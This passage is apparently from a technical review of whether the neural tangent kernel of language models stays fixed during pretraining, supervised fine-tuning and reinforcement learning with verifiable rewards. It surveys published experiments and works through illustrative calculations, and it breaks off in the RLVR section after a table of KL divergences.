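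His experiment used a six-layer transformer language model trained on web text for 40,000 steps. He replaced its MLPs, the fully connected blocks between the attention layers, with MLPs whose first matrix was frozen, standard tangent-kernel models, or tangent-kernel models that imitate the Adam optimiser. The standard kernel models did worse than the frozen MLPs, although neither could learn features in those blocks. The Adam-like kernel models closely matched the frozen MLPs at many widths.

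This is good evidence that the optimiser accounts for part of the gap, and that comparing a kernel trained by plain gradient descent with a network trained with Adam can exaggerate the value of feature learning. It also means that the better-performing kernel models did not have a completely fixed rule. Their kernel stays constant, but their updates still depend on past gradients, as with ordinary Adam.

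The experiment provides less evidence about feature learning itself, because the Adam-like models matched the frozen MLPs and not the ordinary ones. Sernau expects the frozen and ordinary versions to converge at infinite width, but leaves testing this to future work. He also replaced only the MLPs, so the rest of the transformer could presumably still learn features.

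## Pretraining large transformers

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model and usually the longest. The transformer learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and the loss function stays the same throughout.

Measuring the empirical NTK at many points in a pretraining run would show most directly whether the kernel also stays the same. Fort and colleagues made such measurements for image classifiers, but searches found no similar study of a language model. One difficulty is that the full kernel is large, because a language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text.

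The calculation is possible for small language models. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) applies kernel operators to Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters without storing the full matrices. Two ways of computing the kernel of the models' hidden states agreed to within one part in 10,000. Pythia is a family of open models released with checkpoints (copies saved during training), but this test used finished models, so it does not show how their kernels changed over training.

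*On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (2023) tracked a transformer's kernel, but the transformer was shallow and trained with gradient descent. The kernel changed quickly at first, then stayed roughly constant, and it was more stable in wider models. For large language models, the best evidence comes from measurements of their weights and hidden states.

### How hidden states and output weights enter the kernel

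A language model turns the text so far, x, into a final hidden state h(x), which is a list of numbers. It also has a list of weights w for each token in its vocabulary, and the token's logit is w · h(x). These lists of weights make up the readout, or unembedding matrix. If the readout shares no weights with the rest of the model, the kernel for one token's logit in two contexts, x and x′, is

K(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) + w · G(x, x′) w

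The first term comes from training w, like the feature kernel in Yang and Hu's theorem, and the second comes from training all the other weights. The matrix G(x, x′) measures how training on x′ moves the hidden state on x.

Suppose two hidden states have length 1 and an inner product of 0.95. A training step that raises the token's logit by 1 in the first context by changing w will also raise it by 0.95 in the second. If the inner product later falls to 0.2, the same step will raise the logit in the second context by only 0.2. Measurements of h and w therefore give part of the kernel, but not G.

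### The hidden states keep changing shape

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) analysed checkpoints of the larger Pythia models and of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the institute AI2. The OLMo-2 models had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. One measure was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states use.

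The paper found the same three phases at every depth it examined in the network. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) summarises such results as a sharp drop in effective rank, then a recovery, and later another fall as the hidden states concentrate along a few directions. *Logic Before Language* (2026) calls the phases warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking.

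This is good evidence that the kernel changes. Effective rank depends on the inner products between hidden states, and it stays the same if all the hidden states are scaled by the same factor or rotated together. If the effective rank on the same texts differs between two checkpoints, the first term of the kernel must have changed in more than overall size. The second term could cancel this change, but there is no reason to expect it to.

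According to the same summary, the hidden states of different tokens are nearly parallel during long plateaus in the loss, so a correction to w in one context changes the token's logit almost equally in every other context. The model can learn that a token is common, but it can hardly learn through w alone which contexts the token belongs in. Once the hidden states spread out, the same kind of error produces a correction that is more specific to its context.

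### The readout reorganises early

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tracked the readout in three Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and in OLMo-2-7B. They looked for directions that many tokens' weights share and followed each one across 32 checkpoints. Their reorganisation score is high only when several kinds of change happen together, such as directions rotating while they grow or shrink.

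In all four models, the score peaked within the first few per cent of training. In the Pythia models, it peaked between about step 512 and step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through. During this window, categories such as animal nouns became recognisable from the tokens' weights.

The readout also determines how errors reach the rest of the network. Under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden state is a sum of the tokens' weight vectors, each multiplied by the token's predicted probability minus its target. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" come to share a direction, errors on the two words push the hidden state in related ways. The reorganisation therefore changes how errors update the inner layers, as well as how the model turns hidden states into predictions.

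A capability that suddenly appears in a model's outputs may have been present in its hidden states for some time. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B preferred the incorrect "is" to "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He et al. kept the hidden state and replaced only the readout with the one from the end of training, the preference switched to "are".

They also trained small models, with 31 million parameters each, that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Raising this rate made the readout develop earlier and had little effect on the final loss. Under plain gradient descent, quadrupling the readout's learning rate would quadruple the first term of the kernel. So it seems possible to change the function-space rule considerably, and with it the timing of what a model learns, without much effect on the final loss. However, they trained each model only once,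 and models this small may not be representative.

### Different optimisers, similar relative losses

In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether pretraining is lazy. They trained language models with six optimisers and compared each model's weights and hidden states with their initial values. In a model with 124 million parameters, both had moved far from those values after 5,000 steps. If training had been lazy, both would have stayed close to them.

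A shared rotation would also lower the cosine similarity used to compare hidden states, so that result alone is weaker evidence about the kernel than the changes in effective rank.

Their main finding is that a batch of text that was hard for a model trained with one optimiser was about equally hard for a model trained with another. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the models trained with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser, differed by a nearly constant 0.07 across 20,480 batches of held-out text. The result also held for the other optimisers and for moderate changes in architecture, although the models' weights and hidden states grew further apart during training.

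These optimisers turn the same errors into different changes in the function, yet the resulting models agreed. Changing the optimiser therefore need not lead a model to learn some kinds of text at the expense of others. The data mattered much more, and the models no longer agreed when one trained on web pages and the other on academic papers or computer code.

However, models with similar losses can behave differently. The agreement was weaker when models trained on web text were tested on papers or code, and it was not clear on random tokens. Averaging over a batch can also hide differences in how two models treat a rare kind of text.

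Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the training loss is a poor place to look for changes in the rule. Switching from one batch to the next changed the loss about 50 times as much as a single update did, so most of the small bumps in the curve come from differences in the text between batches.

### Lazy layers in a deep transformer

Whether very large transformers can become lazy also depends on their depth. A transformer consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running hidden state. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared ways of scaling these additions. With L blocks, the hidden state follows

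h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−p) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where F_ℓ is the ℓ-th block and p determines how much each block contributes as the network gets deeper. The width-based version of muP has no such factor, which corresponds to p = 0. Dey and colleagues show that p must be at least 0.5 to keep the hidden state from blowing up at initialisation as the depth grows, and they also argue that it should be at most 1.

In their simplest example, the hidden state is a single number and each block computes w₂w₁h. Suppose training changes the two weights by δ₁ and δ₂. The block's contribution then changes by

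L^(−p) (w₂δ₁ + w₁δ₂) h + L^(−p) δ₁δ₂ h

1. For L blocks to change the final hidden state by order 1 together, each has to contribute a change of order 1/L. This requires δ₁ and δ₂ to be of order L^(p−1).
2. The first term is what the linearised block would give, and it is of order 1/L as required.
3. The second term contains both changes, so it is of order L^(p−2). Relative to the first, it is of order L^(p−1).

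With p = 0.5, the second term is about 1/√L times the size of the first. Ignoring constants, that is 10 per cent with 100 blocks and 1 per cent with 10,000, so each block becomes linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper. Dey and colleagues call such layers lazy. With p = 1, the second term stays comparable to the first at any depth. They call this scaling CompleteP because every layer keeps learning features.

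A network can be far from lazy even if each of its layers is lazy, because its kernel can still change. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to any weight is almost proportional to the output, so if training doubles the output, the kernel roughly quadruples, even with p = 0.5 and very many blocks. Similarly, in a real transformer, each block's gradients depend on the hidden state it receives from earlier blocks, and that hidden state changes by order 1.

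Dey and colleagues trained two sets of models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on 20 tokens per parameter. One set had 32 layers, the most efficient shape, and the other had 179 narrower layers.

| Scaling | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers | Compute compared with muP, 32 layers | Compute compared with muP, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP | 2.302 | 2.386 | – | – |
| p = 0.5 (lazy layers) | 2.326 | 2.417 | 19.6% more | 23.7% more |
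| CompleteP (p = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 11.8% less | 34.4% less |

CompleteP's compute savings over muP do not measure the benefit of leaving the lazy regime, because muP already allows feature learning. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a two-layer model, and they attribute the larger saving at 179 layers to that rate suiting deeper muP models less well. Only CompleteP kept roughly the same best learning rate from 2 to 128 layers.

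Comparing p = 0.5 with p = 1 is more informative, since both adjust for depth. The lazy layers (p = 0.5) did worse at both depths. But the best learning rate for p = 0.5 also shifted with depth, so poor tuning may explain some of this gap too. Dey and colleagues offer the link between lazy layers and shifting learning rates as a heuristic and did not test it separately.

### Does width make language models lazy?

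Under muP, an infinitely wide network still learns features, but real models might be too narrow for that limit to describe them. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained muP networks of many widths and treated the widest as a stand-in for the infinite limit. They compared the networks' losses, predictions on individual examples and hidden representations.

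On CIFAR-5m, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer behaved almost like the widest one for one full pass through 5 million images. ImageNet, a harder image dataset, required a width of about 512. Transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000. The trained transformers also had similar attention matrices, which describe how much each token draws on the others.

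As width increased, the changes in these models' representations converged to a roughly fixed pattern. If the models had been approaching the lazy regime, the changes would have kept shrinking. So increasing a model's width does not by itself make its kernel more stable.

On the harder tasks, narrower networks eventually fell behind wider ones, and averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap. Vyas and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has a width of up to 12,288, well above 4,000. But the required width grows with the length of training, and GPT-3 trained on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains. Their results support the infinite-width picture for an early part of a large model's pretraining, but it is unclear how long that part lasts.

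### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Whether these results apply to a particular commercial model depends partly on how its developer scaled the initial weights and learning rates, not just on the model's width. Dey and colleagues trained models with up to 1.9 billion total parameters and describe training large, state-of-the-art models with CompleteP as future work.

If a developer said it used muP, that would be useful evidence that the change in the kernel does not vanish with width, but it would not show how large the change was. If the developer does not disclose its scaling, outsiders have to infer the regime from open models. Open models from different families and of different sizes have shown large changes in their weights or hidden states, so it would be surprising if closed models did not, though nobody outside their developers has measured them.

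### Why theorists still use lazy models

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's loss falls with more parameters, data or compute. Several recent theories of scaling laws use models with fixed features, mainly because the mathematics is otherwise too hard. Simon and colleagues compare simplifying limits like this one to those in physics, such as treating a gas as having infinitely many particles.

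Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, assumes that a transformer stays in the kernel regime and derives how its error falls with compute, first exponentially and then as a power law with exponent 1/7. The proof requires the width to grow at least as the cube of the number of training sequences, among other factors. For only 1,000 sequences, the cube is a billion, far more than the width of any real model.

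Yang says that 1/7, or about 0.143, is in the same range as the exponent of 0.120 measured on Pythia models. This is weak evidence that pretraining is lazy, since models that learn features can produce similar exponents. Yang presents the theory only as a "lazy-regime baseline" that a theory with feature learning should improve on.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, represent a language model with a simpler one that has fixed random features and trains only its output weights. They explain that in a real language model, the features, the noise and the learning-rate schedule all affect the loss at once, so their effects are very hard to separate. They say the simpler model is valuable for its predictions, whether or not it resembles a language model.

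One prediction is that the loss depends on the sum of the learning rates so far and on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. In language models with 124 million and 300 million parameters, runs with different schedules but the same ratio had nearly the same loss at each value of that sum. A formula fitted to one schedule also predicted the loss under another.

A network that learns features should pass this test too, so the success does not show that the features stayed fixed. For small steps of plain gradient descent, which these experiments used, the sum of the learning rates measures how long training has lasted in continuous time, whether or not the kernel changes. The ratio of batch size to learning rate likewise determines the noise per unit of that time.

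Fixed features also make it easier to isolate the effect of the optimiser. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found that for data with a spectrum like that of natural language, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under natural gradient descent, which corrects all components at the same rate. Doubling the model's size would cut the loss by about 8 per cent under gradient descent and 20 per cent under natural gradient descent.

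They acknowledge that their model is lazy and that the advantage may shrink in real language models. In one set of experiments they cite, the speed-up from optimisers of this kind fell from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They propose extending the theory to a two-layer network that learns features, and training GPT-2-sized language models with both AdamW and Muon on ordinary text and on text with a flatter spectrum. Until someone does this work, it is unclear how much of their result depends on fixed features.

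### Mostly early, or throughout?

The evidence that the function-space rule changes during pretraining is strong but indirect. The inner products between hidden states change in shape, and so do the output weights through which errors reach the inner layers. The rule could stay fixed only if the rest of the kernel cancelled these changes, or if the model's current outputs determined the whole kernel, as they do for the probabilities of a very wide classifier. Nothing suggests that either happens in a language model.

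The evidence on timing is less clear. The readout in the Pythia models reorganised most within the first 1.1 per cent of training, and the shallow transformer's kernel also changed mostly at the start. But He and colleagues use their score to find the period when several changes coincide, and the readout can keep changing after that. Their dates are also approximate, because Pythia's public checkpoints around then are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

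The choice of time scale also matters here. The window from step 512 to step 1,600 covers less than 1 per cent of Pythia's 143,000 steps, but about 10 per cent of the run on a logarithmic scale. Vyas and colleagues found that in image classifiers, a kernel that seemed to stabilise early kept improving at a steady rate in logarithmic time. The same could be true of language models.

The best evidence of later change comes from the hidden states, whose effective rank drops at first, recovers and then falls again. So the rule probably changes fastest early on and continues to change for much of pretraining. It is not known how much the later changes affect what a model learns. One way to find out would be to repeat the linearisation experiment by Fort and colleagues on a language model, training each linearised copy on the same text as the original. If copies linearised from some checkpoint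 onwards matched the original's loss, later changes in the kernel would matter little for the loss.

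## Supervised fine-tuning of language models

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on examples of a narrower task, such as questions paired with good answers. The loss is often the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and the run is much shorter. The kernel might therefore barely change during fine-tuning, even though it changed a lot during pretraining.

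### How a model can become lazy after pretraining

Under Chizat and colleagues' criterion, training is lazy if the distance from the outputs to the targets, multiplied by the curvature, is small compared with the squared gradient. Pretraining can help meet this criterion by bringing the outputs closer to the new targets and by strengthening the kernel along patterns that the new task needs.

The balanced deep linear network shows both effects. When it learns a component from w = 0.01 to w = 1, the component's kernel eigenvalue, 2w, rises from 0.02 to 2. If fine-tuning then moves w to 1.05, the eigenvalue rises only 5 per cent, to 2.1, so this component is nearly lazy. But if fine-tuning makes the same change of 0.05 in a component that pretraining left at 0.01, the eigenvalue rises sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12. A small change in the outputs is therefore lazy only if pretraining has already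 built up the kernel along the pattern that has to change.

"Fixed" here means fixed from a learned starting point. The pretrained model's kernel contains the distinctions the network learned in pretraining, such as the one between the two neighbouring houses in the transfer example, so lazy fine-tuning can use these learned features even though it cannot learn new ones.

### Fourteen tasks and the role of the prompt

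In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 tasks, including judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each run used 16 or 64 examples per class, and they repeated it with five random samples.

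Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the model, while prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling in a blank. To classify a review as positive or negative, for example, prompt-based fine-tuning adds "It was" and a blank after the review, then compares the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". This keeps the pretrained output layer and makes the task resemble pretraining.

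Malladi and colleagues proved that prompt-based fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows if the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, measured before fine-tuning starts, shrinks to zero with width on every example. This condition assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task, given a suitable prompt. A model with a new, random output layer cannot meet the condition, however good the layers below it are.

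The experiments compared the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with that of the pretrained model's kernel fitted to the same examples. These are some of the results with prompts, 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning accuracy | Kernel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
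| Entailment (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Without prompts, it fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. The new output layer does not fully explain the larger gap, because that layer was trained alone before the whole model was fine-tuned.

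A kernel can match fine-tuning's accuracy even if fine-tuning itself is not lazy, so Malladi and colleagues also tested for laziness more directly, using two criteria. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change by less than 2.0 on average. Eight tasks consistently met both criteria. These thresholds are generous. If the 2.0 is relative to an entry's initial size, then network A from the first section, whose kernel triples, would be exactly at the limit. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements.

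The paper attributes most of the kernel's failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt was only a blank and a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompt produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". This is plausible, but the theory's main idea, that a model is lazy when it can almost do the task already, doesn't predict the results very well. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was near chance on RTE, where the kernel did well, and much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where it did badly. One possible reason is that accuracy before fine-tuning reflects how far the outputs have to move, but not how strong the kernel already is along the required patterns.

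On MNLI and SNLI, the kernel's average change under stochastic gradient descent stayed below the threshold in every sample, but the kernel predicted poorly. Either the threshold was too loose or the changes that mattered were in components that contribute little to the average.

Whether fine-tuning is lazy also depends on the learning rate. On AG News, a news-topic task, the kernel did well even though fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but that the most accurate runs used a larger one.

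For Adam, they derived a different kernel. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam roughly moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so only the signs of the gradients matter. The kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

where x′ is the training example. This kernel is not symmetric. If the gradients at two inputs are (3, −1) and (1, 2), a step that raises the second output by training on it also raises the first, in proportion to 3 − 1 = 2. But a step that raises the first lowers the second, in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1. The size of the residual also drops out, as it did earlier for Adam with a very short memory. Even when this kernel is fixed, fine-tuning with Adam therefore applies a different pattern of pressure from gradient descent.

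The same framework helps to explain LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. At the start, LoRA's gradients are a random projection of the full gradients. Such projections roughly preserve inner products, so LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the two matrices are not too thin. If full fine-tuning is not lazy, however, we can infer little from this about the model LoRA eventually produces.

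All of this evidence comes from classification with few examples, in one fairly small model. Malladi and colleagues warn that their theory for Adam may not describe longer training, and a linear model is indeed a poor fit for long supervised runs on reasoning traces.

### Influence that keeps its proportions

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, make a weaker claim about larger language models. They ask how one training step on an example x with answer y changes the model's log-probabilities on another input x′. To first order in the learning rate η, the change is

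Δ log π(x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The rightmost factor, G, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits on x. The empirical NTK, K, converts this derivative into a change in the logits on x′. A then converts the changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting from each one the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If a training step on question A initially affects question B three times as much as question C, a later step on A still has about three times the effect on B. The kernel can grow or shrink overall, so learning can speed up or slow down while its proportions stay about the same. This resembles the late phase of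 training in the deep linear network, when the kernel has aligned with the task and only its size changes.

The 2025 paper goes further and suggests that the relative influence between examples in post-training may be similar to that in pretraining. This seems reasonable for the end of pretraining, where fine-tuning begins. It is much less likely for pretraining as a whole, because the hidden states and the readout change so much during it.

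Ren and Sutherland propose that large kernel entries explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with a phrase or fact from the training answer to question B. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula to study over-refusal, when a model refuses harmless requests. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper considers only the first token of the answer.

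Even if K is fixed, A and G change with the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the probability of the least likely one. Let K be the identity, so that the change in each logit depends only on its own error. The logits then change in proportion to 0.9, 0.09 and −0.99. After a step of size 0.1, the probability of the middle answer has fallen by about 7 per cent, although the loss did not target it, and the probability of the most likely answer has risen.

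Ren and Sutherland call this kind of concentration the squeezing effect. They use it to explain a problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the answers come from a fixed dataset and training runs too long, even the preferred answers become less likely. A fixed kernel therefore doesn't guarantee that training will keep making a desired answer more likely.

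### What a cosine similarity of 0.99 leaves open

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a stable kernel when they used LoRA to fine-tune two recent language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to judge the sentiment of financial text. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. This is equivalent to a change of less than 0.01 in the kernel distance that Fort and colleagues used for image classifiers.

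This sounds almost constant, but a cosine of 0.99 leaves considerable room for change. If we split the current kernel into a multiple of the initial kernel and a part orthogonal to it, the orthogonal part has a relative size of

√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14

About 14 per cent of the kernel's norm can lie in new directions, which is small compared with the largest eigenvalue but can be far larger than the small eigenvalues.

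In the earlier example of a kernel with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, fine-tuning could raise the second eigenvalue to 0.14 while the cosine similarity stayed just above 0.99. The network would then learn that component 140 times as fast. If the kernel instead had a hundred components with eigenvalues of 0.001, each of those eigenvalues could grow to 14 times its size without bringing the cosine similarity below 0.99.

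The cosine is even less informative if one component dominates the kernel. In the kernel that Jacot and colleagues measured on handwritten digits, the component with almost the same output on every image had an eigenvalue about 42 times the next largest. If the kernel consisted of only its three leading components, deleting the second and third would still leave a cosine of about 0.9996 with the original. A language model's kernel may be less dominated by one component, but this example shows why one should also measure the change along individual components, or at least remove the part that all examples share before computing the cosine.

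Wang and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays at or above 1 − ε, training follows the dynamics of the initial kernel with time rescaled, plus an error term. At ε = 0.01, the bound on this term is again about 14 per cent of the initial kernel's norm, times the size of the residual. Early in fine-tuning, when most of the residual lies in components with large eigenvalues, the initial kernel may predict training well. Later, if the remaining residual lies mostly in a component with an eigenvalue of 0.001, the error term could be 140 times as large as the initial kernel's contribution, and the theorem would no longer constrain training much.

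Computing the exact kernel of such large models takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by summing a model's outputs and taking the inner product of the sum's gradients at two inputs. If the outputs are logits, their sum has no effect on the predicted probabilities, because a softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit. The approximation is therefore only useful if the gradients of different outputs are nearly unrelated. Wang and colleagues report similarities below 0.02, but with 1,000 outputs, the inner product contains 999,000 cross terms, which pair different outputs, and only 1,000 terms that pair an output with itself. If all the cross terms had the same sign, even a similarity of 0.02 would make their total about 20 times as large as that of the other terms. The approximation is safer if the cross terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

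Wang and colleagues used the initial kernel to choose general examples that should help with a specialised subject, such as medicine or law. Adding these to 1,000 specialised examples raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from the specialised examples alone. However, randomly chosen general examples also helped, and the kernel does not have to stay fixed during training to rank examples usefully.

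### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning lazy

One can also force fine-tuning to be lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) do this by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and λ is now the penalty strength, not an eigenvalue.

The loss pulls the weights away from θ₀ at a speed of at most some number G, which depends on the initial error and the size of the output gradients. The penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ times their distance d from θ₀. So d grows at a rate of at most G − λd, which gives

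d ≤ G (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

With G = 1, the bound after 10 units of time is 6.3 for λ = 0.1 and 0.2 for λ = 5. Without the penalty, the bound would be 10 and would keep growing. If the output's gradients change smoothly with the weights, the kernel can change by at most a multiple of d. A strong enough penalty therefore keeps training close to linear, much as Plenk and colleagues showed for very wide classifiers.

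Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version, but this bound grows with time and does not vanish for large λ. Their proof applies the penalty only to the fine-tuned model. A strong penalty then keeps that model from fitting the data as closely as the linearised one does, so the two can diverge even if the kernel hardly changes.

The experiments tested the penalty with LoRA on RoBERTa-base, using cross-entropy and AdamW, although the theory assumes squared error and gradient descent. The tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying sentiment (SST-2). The gap in the table is the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

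| λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their pretrained values, and accuracy fell little up to λ = 10. But on SST-2, the gap was larger with weak penalties than with none. At λ = 10 on that dataset, the weights moved 87 per cent less than without a penalty, but the gap was only 17 per cent smaller. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of how linear training is.

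Their experiments also used a selective penalty, which acts on a set of weights only when pulling them back towards θ₀ would not raise the loss. If the weights move straight from θ₀ towards a solution, with the loss falling all the way, this penalty never acts. The bound for a constant penalty therefore doesn't directly apply to it.

If the kernel is nearly fixed, its eigenvalues before fine-tuning should help predict the result. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel on 32 examples per dataset and found that accuracy after fine-tuning tended to be higher on datasets with a smaller ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest (after adding a small constant to each). But datasets also differ in difficulty, which could also explain this pattern. Within the Yelp review dataset, the ratio ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between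 88.20 and 88.24 per cent. They attribute this partly to differences in the kind and number of weights trained.

None of this shows that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say their analysis covers only fine-tuning with a penalty, though they suspect that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes also tends to stay near the pretrained weights.

### How pretraining affects what fine-tuning can change

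Whether fine-tuning is lazy can depend on how the weights were balanced between layers before pretraining. Suppose two networks compute f(x) = uvx, where u is the hidden weight and v is the output weight. After pretraining, one has u = 2 and v = ½, and the other has u = ½ and v = 2, so both compute f(x) = x. We reset v to 0, as if giving each network a new output layer, and fine-tune both until uv = 1 again.

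The two networks compute the same function after pretraining and have the same fine-tuning task, but their kernels change by different amounts. In the first network, the kernel factor u² + v² increases from 4 to about 4.5, so fine-tuning is nearly lazy. In the second, it increases eightfold, from 0.25 to about 2.0.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) describes four fine-tuning regimes in diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own weights. When several solutions fit the fine-tuning data, the initial weights determine which one training reaches.

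If fine-tuning is lazy and depends on pretraining, the network favours features that pretraining has already strengthened. It behaves as if there were a penalty of b²/|p| for using a feature with strength b, where p is the feature's strength after pretraining. For the same b, the penalty is 100 times smaller for a feature with p = 1 than for one with p = 0.01. This is kernel regression with a learned kernel. Fine-tuning can also be lazy without depending on pretraining, if the initial weights or the new output weights are so large that what pretraining learned has little effect.

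In a rich regime that ignores pretraining, the network prefers solutions with few features, whether or not pretraining used them. An intermediate regime, between this one and lazy training, combines some reuse of pretrained features with some preference for few features. Anguita and colleagues proved that a network cannot have the strongest form of both. If the new task needs only a few of the old features, the intermediate regime can generalise better than lazy reuse because the network can select among the old features.

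They then pretrained a residual network on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random splits. Networks that started pretraining with smaller weights in their earlier layers generally did better after fine-tuning, though the ranking of the scales was not always consistent. After fine-tuning, the hidden representations used fewer dimensions but stayed aligned with the pretrained ones, as the theory predicts for the intermediate regime.

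Anguita and colleagues also tested transformers on modular addition, but they did not test language models. Their theory assumes that fine-tuning starts with the output weights reset and the network outputting zero for every input. A language model usually keeps its output weights, so it starts from the function it learned in pretraining, which may already be close to the new targets.

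## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward function stays the same throughout training, but the training examples are the model's own answers, which change as it learns.

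Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm. It samples a group of answers to each problem, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

The function-space rule can stay the same even when the training data change. If the kernel is fixed and every step uses fresh answers, the model's current probabilities determine which answers it samples on average, and therefore the average next change. In practice, GRPO samples answers from a slightly older copy of the model, and most runs use a version of Adam, so the next change also depends on recent history.

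### A close fit to the linearised model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that RLVR is lazy. They took public models from before and after tuning, linearised each one around its pre-tuning weights, and evaluated the linearised version at the tuned weights. They then measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's predictions and the linearised version's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

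| Tuned model | Parameters | Training | KL from linearised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-SFT | 8 billion | Supervised | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Supervised | 12.7 |
| DeepCoder | 1.5 billion | RLVR | 0.125 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | RLVR | 0.060 |
| Polaris | 4 billion | RLVR | 0.052 |
| GT-Qwen3 | 8 billion | RLVR | 0.042 |

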